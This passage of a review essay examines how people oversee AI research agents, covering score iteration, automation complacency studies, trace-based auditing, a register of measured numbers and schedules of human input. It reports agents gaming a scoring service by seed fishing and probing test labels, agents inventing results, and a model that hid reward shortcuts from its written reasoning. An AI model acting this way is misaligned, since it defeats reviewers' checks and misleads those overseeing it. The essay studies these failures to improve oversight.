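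METR's original measurements showed time horizons growing exponentially, and Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update found the same growth for some capabilities. The update added much longer tasks because estimates above 16 hours had become unreliable. Success still falls as tasks get longer, but longer tasks are also harder, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of run length.

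The original tasks were also neater than most research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Long runs can also go wrong without any single error. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 consecutive experiments over ten weeks. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the improvement on the first benchmark. Dozens of experiments then achieved little until people gave the agent access to the literature and changed several other things at the same time. This is a single run, but it suggests people may need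 to intervene in a long project even when every step is correct.

### Execution and iteration

Letting an agent run its own code seems to matter less than one might expect. In one part of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 designing experiments for a separate coding agent with the same model doing everything itself. Its efficiency was 0.84 times the expert's with the coding agent and 0.80 times when it worked alone, a difference well within the noise. Only one of its 48 solo runs ended with a submission that broke the rules. But neither arrangement had a person approving each experiment, so the test didn't measure the effect of human approval.

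Iteration is more worrying, especially when an agent can keep trying methods against the same score. If an agent tries 20 useless methods and each has a 5% chance of looking successful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The highest score also overstates how good the winning method is. Among 150 equally good methods with one noisy score each, the best would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value.

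Wen and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents exploited unlimited submissions to the scoring service. Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. In a coding task, they ran programs they were supposed to assess without running. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

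The 0.97 was a poor guide to results on new problems. One of two leading methods worked on both of the other datasets, but the second failed on one of them. Wen and colleagues then tried a leading method on a production model at Anthropic, and its half-point gain was within the noise, though they suspect that their own adaptation was at fault.

Chen and colleagues added more safeguards. Their agents never saw the test examples and had to describe each method in writing before learning its score. A monitor compared the description with the code, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to one benchmark. For all ten faults, the top method also outperformed the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

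A later check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The check may have missed some cases, since it relied on the same model as the agents. The two projects also differed in model and task, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that iteration is much safer when the agent can't influence or repeatedly query the final test.

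Reviewers can't rely on cheating alone as the warning sign, because an agent can cause problems while following its instructions. Safdar and Saadeldin studied an agent that followed its instruction to keep a change if it beat the current best result and discard it otherwise. This rule made the agent favour small, safe changes, and such a rule will also tend to keep some changes that won only by luck. But restricting how an agent iterates can also worsen its performance, as Wen and colleagues found in preliminary tests of agents given a fixed sequence of steps.

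### The effect of the model

The model can matter more than any of these dimensions, at least for some failures. In AutoResearchEval, invented results were about twelve times as common with Qwen3.7-max as with Claude Opus 4.8, although both used the same software and had the same tasks and level of autonomy. Unsupported claims varied far less, and Opus 4.8 overclaimed slightly more often than average. With a stronger model, reviewers may therefore have less need to check for invented results but just as much need to check whether the conclusions follow.

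In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 29% of Claude Haiku 4.5's under neutral instructions. The auditor was also Sonnet 4.5, so it may have favoured its own style of work. Even so, anyone who compares a highly autonomous system on one model with a closely supervised system on another could easily mistake an effect of the model for an effect of autonomy.

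The surrounding software might also matter, but Fei and colleagues can't separate its effect from the model's because they ran each model in only one framework.

### A provisional ranking

The ranking omits disclosure because disclosure mainly affects whether anyone finds a failure. When Fei and colleagues gave an AI judge only a run's transcript, it found 63.5% of the failures experts had marked. A judge with the code, data and logs found 80.7%, but it also had a more structured procedure.

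The other five dimensions are ranked by how strongly they probably predict methodological failure. The confidence given for each dimension is confidence in its rank.

| Place | Dimension | Confidence | Reason for the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgment, without an external check | Moderate | Several kinds of evidence agree, but no experiment has changed only who judges |
| 2 | Iteration, against a score the agent can query repeatedly | Moderate | The statistics are well understood and the cases are clear, but the frequency depends on the test's design |
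| 3 | Run length | Low | More steps allow more errors, but nobody knows the rate per step or how strongly errors cluster |
| 4 | Initiative | Low | The direct comparisons conflict and measure performance only |
| 5 | Execution | Low | The closest test found no difference, but it did not vary human approval |

The ranking of judgment and iteration above the other three dimensions is more certain than the ranking of judgment above iteration. One good experiment could easily change the lower rankings. Execution would rank much higher in a list of risks to equipment, security or irreplaceable samples, which a single unapproved action can harm.

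## Automation complacency in human reviewers

When an agent judges its own results and nothing else checks them, a human reviewer may be the last safeguard. Psychologists have studied how well people check automated systems since long before research agents existed, mainly with simulated cockpits, power plants and medical images. In these experiments, people often miss the system's mistakes, and the mistakes can be harder to catch when the system is more reliable.

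### Why attention moves elsewhere

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appeared when people were doing several things at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one. Neglecting a manual task causes problems immediately, while neglecting an automated one usually doesn't, so people spend less time checking the machine. This does no harm while the machine works, which strengthens the habit, but when the machine fails they are probably looking at something else. Both experts and novices were affected, and simple practice did not solve the problem.

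Checking less can be sensible. A scientist who supervises five agents, one of which almost never fails, should probably spend more time on the other four. Missing a failure of the reliable agent would not prove that the scientist was complacent. To establish complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less than the task required, for example by recording which information they opened before accepting a result.

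In the fly study, a complacent reviewer would never open the trace, while a biased reviewer could read it and still accept the agent's account. Parasuraman and Manzey think the two tendencies overlap, because a person can also look at the right file without thinking about it. Requiring reviewers to open every file would therefore help with complacency but might do little about bias.

### Constant and variable reliability

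*Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Volunteers who were not pilots steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults, and the volunteers had to step in whenever it missed one.

For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of the faults, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, the share alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the alternating system caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system caught 33%. Whether the constant share was high or low made little difference. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

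The experiment therefore shows that when people have other work, they stop monitoring a system that behaves consistently, not that they simply pay less attention the more reliable a system is. Having other work is realistic for a researcher who runs several agents while writing a grant application, but the result is less worrying for a reviewer who does nothing else.

Even a dedicated reviewer has trouble with rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find objects in cluttered images without any automation. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searching an image differs from reading an analysis, but the result suggests that a reviewer could miss a larger share of an agent's errors as they become rarer, even if the reviewer doesn't trust the agent.

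### Better routine work and worse recovery

Automated systems also differ in how much of a task they take over, which is called the degree of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report that their 2014 meta-analysis found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

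The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more of one function, or if it took over a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

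| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the system works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the system breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system and the process it controls are doing. The team also counted overlooking a problem the system had not reported, or following wrong advice, as a loss of awareness. The last row is therefore the closest to research review, but its evidence is mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The breakdown result is less relevant because it measures how well people did the task by hand after the automation stopped, and a research agent that stops working is easy to notice.

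The team also concluded that the harm is greatest when a system goes from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 in the six experiments that crossed this boundary, but only two of the six measured that performance, and members of the same team ran both. This is weak support for a rule that people should make every decision about actions.

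In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how the degree of automation affected licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about predictions from simple laboratory tasks.

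Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex workplaces, but they argue that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the effect. A valve failed in the plant while the computer support kept working, so it is not surprising that the support helped crews deal with the failure. The awareness questions covered which readings were important but not their current values. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion.

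The objection about the valve seems decisive for research agents, because a reviewer has to catch the agent's own errors. The nuclear experiment is still a good reason not to expect the same effects in experts as in students, who were the participants in most of the 18 experiments. Clinical experiments are a better test because they give wrong advice to qualified professionals.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

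In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, then wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
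|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Rare errors can't explain this, because 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. The result fits automation bias better than complacency. But every rating came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

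In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined a set of mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the full results, published in July 2026. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

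The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. With the AI, they made 0.44 fixations per second in these cases instead of 0.47, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. That would again be closer to bias than to complacency, although these averages may not show how the readers looked at the cancer itself.

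The AI's false alarms did no such damage. Of the cancer-free cases that the AI had flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it. Dismissing a wrong mark seems easier than noticing a missing one. In research, this would make an agent's omissions, such as an unreported failed experiment, more dangerous than claims the reviewer can see and question.

The test had only ten readers and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening. The Radiological Society of North America reports a more positive result from an eye-tracking experiment in which twelve radiologists read 150 examinations. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. MASAI also found no overall harm from AI support in screening. These findings are compatible with the test's result, because AI that is usually right can improve average performance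 while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw correct suggestions, and the other saw some suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and only about 70% consulted the model, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected them.

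People may also lose the skill they need for review. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

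The doctors had used AI regularly for only about three months, a short time to lose a skill built over more than 2,000 procedures. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. A heavier workload could also have contributed, since the study was observational and total colonoscopies at the centres, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The study is suggestive evidence that using AI can weaken unaided work. By extrapolation, a scientist who hasn't personally analysed data for a year might also become worse at spotting an agent's mistakes.

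### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in their ordinary work in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can approve all actions in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

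Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9%.

These figures may reflect complacency, in which users who have seen the agent succeed many times stop checking its actions, as Parasuraman and Manzey would expect. Interruptions would rise even if users paid less attention, because a user who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, but a user who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt to stop it. The rate per turn could also hide a fall in the rate per action. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of turns would mean fewer interruptions per action than before.

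Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which experienced users have found a better way to supervise. They let routine work run and have learned to recognise when something is wrong and step in. This is plausible, since clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day is a poor use of attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people supervised less carefully. But Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it work with fewer pauses.

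The two readings differ in how many of the agent's errors they predict users will catch. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 turns, and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. If those interruptions stop 40 of the mistakes, the user is monitoring well. If they stop only five, and the other 85 happen because the agent is slow or the user has changed plans, the user is missing 90% of the mistakes. Anthropic's figures would be the same in both cases. The reasons for interrupting don't distinguish the cases either, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

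To tell these interpretations apart, researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes, perhaps from defects found later or from mistakes they had inserted. They could then measure what share of the mistakes users caught, how quickly, and whether this changed with experience. They should follow the same people over time, because users who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who stop after ten. They should also separate visible failures, such as a crashed program, from wrong results that look right, because complacency would probably show up most clearly in the latter.

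Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder work. In agents that customers built on its models, a person was involved in some form in 87% of the simplest actions and 67% of the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

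Anthropic recommends against requiring people to approve every action, since this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The clinical evidence partly supports this, because people still accepted wrong advice when they were present and looking at the result. But stepping in only when something goes wrong requires a visible sign of trouble, which in software is often a failed test. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it. Much of research is like this, and many of the methodological failures in AutoResearchEval came with working code and plausible numbers.

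### Reviewers who are weaker than the system

A more fundamental objection to human review is that reviewers may introduce more errors than they remove. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis whenever the two disagreed would usually make the result worse.

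Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often they correct wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. If *e* is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of right answers the reviewer spoils, then review improves accuracy only if:

*e* × *f* > (1 − *e*) × *h*

Suppose a system is right 83% of the time and a reviewer corrects a fifth of its errors. The reviewer improves the results only if they spoil fewer than about 4% of the correct answers. If the system improves to 99% and the reviewer still corrects a fifth of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.2%. A reviewer who keeps spoiling the same share of correct answers can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse.

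Experiments confirm that people often fail to improve a stronger system's results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were also larger on decisions than on creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. With stronger systems, people would probably make the result worse on more tasks.

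*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians were questioning the model rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis, so part of the shortfall may come from the way they questioned it.

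These results count against letting a weaker reviewer overrule the system, but review can take other forms. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy is the most demanding of the three, and Vaccaro and colleagues show that it is uncommon. Even without synergy, detecting errors can be useful if the reviewer's doubts lead to a new test.

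Research usually allows time for a reviewer who doubts an agent's result to ask for a repeat analysis or an external check instead of substituting a different conclusion. If the doubt is mistaken, the check uses time and computing power but doesn't by itself make a correct result wrong. Finding a specific fault can also require less ability than producing the work. A statistician who could not have designed an agent's experiment may still notice that it used the test data twice. Similarly, a physician who is much worse at diagnosis than MAI-DxO might catch a test result entered under the wrong patient's name.

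Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm. A scientist who signs off on an agent's paper in an unfamiliar field is in this position. The signature doesn't make the paper more reliable, and it may lead others to check the paper less.

### Countermeasures and how well they work

Periodically returning an automated task to the person is one of the older remedies for complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates complacency with a neural network, describes its benefits as empirically well understood. In flight-simulator experiments, a period of manual control improved people's monitoring after the automation resumed. A laboratory could have scientists analyse an occasional dataset themselves, which might also help preserve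 their skills, although the flight experiments did not test that. However, an analysis that takes an agent an hour could take a scientist weeks.

Experiencing automation failures also helps reduce complacency. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser make rare errors during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its recommendations than the others did, but their checking was still incomplete. This is better evidence for showing reviewers an agent's actual mistakes than for only warning them that it can be wrong. A related practice is to keep planting errors after training.

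Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer accountable only for finishing on time might not benefit.

Another approach makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. People also liked the most effective designs least, so organisations may be tempted to drop them. A reviewer of an agent's study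 could list the controls the experiment needs before reading which ones the agent used.

More information about the system is a less certain remedy. According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency can support situation awareness and so reduce the problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. But the 2014 meta-analysis did not find an effect of clearer displays across its 18 experiments, perhaps because there were too few of them. An agent's explanation could strengthen bias if it makes a wrong answer more convincing.

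Adding reviewers may help less than expected. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. Two reviewers who read the same confidently worded summary can make the same mistake. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, as saying that there is no established remedy for the loss of skill.

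Most of these remedies therefore reduce the problem without solving it. Most of the experiments behind them lasted only hours or days, while the procedures were still new enough to hold people's attention. Reviewers who use a checklist carefully in the first week could be clicking through it without thinking by the sixth month.

### People who review research

None of the experiments above asked people to review research by an AI agent. The gauges in the flight simulator had a normal range, and the mammograms had a known answer. Someone reviewing an agent's study must often first decide what counts as an error. This could make bias worse, because the reviewer has little to check the agent's account against. It could also make complacency less likely, since an unfamiliar question may hold a scientist's interest better than a row of gauges.

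For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper and about three in the last, and training had only small effects. No machine was involved, so automation complacency can't explain the low detection rates. These results suggest that reviewers of agents' papers would miss many methodological failures even if they stayed fully alert.

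A direct test for research agents would combine these designs. Two groups of scientists would review a series of agent reports with the full traces. Most of the first group's reports would contain a serious methodological failure, and very few of the second group's would. Both groups would eventually receive the same flawed report. If the second group caught fewer of its faults, the agent's reliability would have made the reviewers less effective. Records of the files they opened would help show whether they hadn't checked the traces or had checked them and still accepted the agent's account. The series would have to continue for weeks. The scientists would also need to review the reports alongside their other work, because the 1993 experiment found complacency only when people had something else to do.

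## What reviewers should inspect and when they should step in

Even an alert reviewer can find only the faults that show in the available material. Peer reviewers usually see the finished paper and sometimes its code, so Luo and colleagues tested how much difference access to an agent's traces and code would make.

They built an automated auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and used it to check projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for the four faults from the team's earlier tests, one at a time. For each fault, the team assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the auditor only the paper in one condition, and the paper, traces and code in the other.

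Accuracy, the share of verdicts that were correct, was 51.4% with the paper alone and 74.0% with everything. Guessing would have scored 50%, because half the projects were faulty. Accuracy combines missed faults with false alarms, so the table shows the two kinds of error separately.

| Fault | Found, paper alone | Found, with traces and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with traces and code |
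|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Results selected by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30% |

Traces help auditors detect when an experiment was selected by its test score. The paper presents the winning experiment, while the trace also contains the losing ones, so the auditor can check whether the winner was ahead only on the test data. With access to the trace, detection of this fault doubled and false alarms barely changed. Detection of leaked test data improved by a similar amount and false alarms fell sharply, but the team had planted those leaks by hand and edited the logs to match, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

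The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice because most papers may not have a given fault. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers leak test data, and that the auditor performs at its overall average. With traces and code, it would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have the fault. With the paper alone, it would flag 47 faulty papers and 399 sound ones, hardly better than picking papers at random. The auditor could help decide which papers a person reads first, but it shouldn't reject papers by itself. Newer models would probably do better.

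Fei and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. Recall, the share of real failures that a reviewer finds, was 63.5% for their judge that read only the transcript and 80.7% for the one with access to all the files. Precision, the share of reported failures that the experts had also marked, rose from 70.2% to 85.4%, so the higher recall did not come simply from reporting more failures. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 92.1%, but this is less informative because most of the 45 failure patterns are absent from any one run, and a judge that reported nothing would still be right about most of them.

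However, the two judges differed in procedure as well as access. The first gave its verdict in a single step. The second could open files and run code, worked through each stage of the research, and had to support every finding with a log line, file name, code identifier or exact number. Fei and colleagues conclude that reviewers need the files in practice. This is plausible for failures such as code that contradicts the report, but part of the gain may come from the stricter procedure. Human reviewers could easily adopt the rule about evidence, which would encourage them to open the files.

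Neither experiment tested people. A scientist might understand a trace better than these models did, or might give up after the first twenty steps. Because software doesn't get tired, it makes sense to automate as much of the checking as possible.

### A register of measured numbers

A program can easily check that every number in a paper matches a measurement, which is tedious for a person to do. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent with this check built in.

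AutoResearchClaw turns an idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. As its experiments run, it records every value they produce in a register, including the average and spread for each condition and the result for each random seed. The software that reports these values is read-only, so the agent's experiment code can't change how it is measured. The part of the system that writes the paper can read the register but not edit it, and it receives completed results tables.

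After the agent writes a draft, a program looks up each number in the register under the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder. Because the conditions must match too, this should also catch some real numbers that the agent has attached to the wrong experiment.

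Liu and colleagues tested the register by running the system with and without it. The system worked on ten machine-learning topics without human help, making three attempts at each, and the team kept the best-scoring paper per topic. A paper counted as accepted if an AI judge gave it at least 5 out of 10. Three papers were accepted with the register and five without it, but a manual check found that three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. That leaves two accepted papers with real numbers, so there is no sign that the register blocked sound work. An AI judge can therefore accept a paper with invented results.

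A measurement can pass the register's check without answering the research question. One of the ten topics was cross-validation, a family of methods for estimating how well a model will work on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the existing data. The agent was supposed to find out which method works best when data are scarce. In a run without human input, all eight methods it compared had exactly zero error and zero variation. The experiment had gone wrong, but the zeros were genuine outputs, so they passed the check, and the agent wrote a complete paper about the comparison.

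An automated checker had detected the identical results and issued a warning, but the run continued. The system's instructions also called for a small pilot run to catch this problem before the main experiment. The missing safeguard was a rule that the warning must stop the run until someone has looked at it. A person who saw the eight results side by side would have realised within seconds that they were useless, much as the plot of left and right legs let the fly researchers quickly check their labels.

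In a second run on the same topic, the system had guidance to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one fit within the time limit, and that the paper claimed nothing beyond the logged measurements. This run compared nine procedures, found real differences and stated its limitations. Its paper scored 8 instead of 4. Reviewers can probably let software check that numbers match and spend their time on whether the experiment could have answered the question.

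### The limits of written reasoning

A trace usually includes the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. This is often the easiest part of a trace to read, but it can omit what a reviewer is looking for.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

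In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A reviewer who relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed about one in nine of them at the start of this run and more than one in three at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a research agent. But a laboratory that buys an agent often can't find out how the developer trained its reasoning, so it is safest to treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of a problem and the lack of one as weak evidence that the work is sound.

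The code, commands and outputs are more dependable because they record what the agent did. In AutoResearchEval, the agent that submitted the known solution sin(πx) said so in its log, but the submitted program would have shown this even without the log entry.

### Seven schedules for human input

Reviewers also have to decide when to check the work. Liu and colleagues compared seven schedules of human input to AutoResearchClaw, testing each on the same ten topics. An AI judge again scored the papers, with 5 out of 10 as the threshold for acceptance.

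| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Average score of valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three checkpoints | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Six targeted interventions | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
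| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Approval of every step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |
| Early only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Late only | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a percentage of valid papers, so the six targeted interventions score 87.5% (seven out of eight). The table instead counts accepted papers out of all ten topics, because a scientist who gets no usable paper has not been helped. Most of the 13 invalid runs ended when the system refused to write a paper without usable measurements. Some runs lacked a software package or a dataset, and others had planned more experiments than they could finish.

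The schedule with six targeted interventions did best on both measures. Its papers scored 3.21 points higher than those from full autonomy and 2.16 points higher than those from approval of every step, with each comparison limited to topics where both schedules produced a valid paper. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions are better than no oversight or constant oversight.

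The experiment is too small to establish this firmly. If two schedules were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven accepted papers versus five about 65% of the time, and one as large as seven versus two about 7% of the time. Each schedule also had only one run per topic, and agents' results can vary a lot between attempts. In the separate test of the register, the best of three fully autonomous attempts scored 5.62 on average, higher than the average with three checkpoints, but only three of those papers reached the threshold, compared with five.

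The scoring is another weakness. For the cross-validation topic, the published scores come from AutoResearchClaw's own final quality check, which is also one of the stages that received human input under the best schedule. If the other scores have the same source, the scoring was not independent of the system or the human input.

The paper is also unclear about how much human input each schedule involved. A table lists six interventions for the targeted schedule and 23 for approval of every step, but the text gives 19 and 29. The targeted schedule could add pauses when the system was uncertain, which might explain its higher number, but Liu and colleagues do not say so. The targeted schedule required about a quarter as many interventions as approval of every step according to the table, but about two-thirds as many according to the text, so it would save much less of a reviewer's time if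 the text is correct.

No people acted as reviewers during the runs; an appendix explains that the team scripted the expert interventions in advance. This setup leaves out the ways real reviewers can fail, such as getting bored, trusting the agent too much or approving work without reading it. The experiment therefore tests where expert guidance is useful if it always arrives, but not whether a real expert would provide it.

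This makes it puzzling that approving every step did poorly. That schedule covered all six targeted stages, and Liu and colleagues state that each schedule received the same input at the stages it covered. Most of its other stages received a bare approval. Liu and colleagues suggest these approvals added noise, but they did not test this, and the gap could also be due to chance. With real reviewers, approving every step might do even worse, because the dull approvals could make people less attentive at the stages that matter.

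### Early and late review

Early and late reviews can correct different mistakes. In the early-only schedule, guidance on one topic cut an unworkable plan of 240 experimental combinations to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But nobody later checked whether the paper's claims matched the results, and the schedule's average score was only slightly higher than with full autonomy. The late-only schedule produced some of the strongest individual papers because the guidance limited the claims to what the agent had measured, but it could not make up for a run that had no useful measurements.

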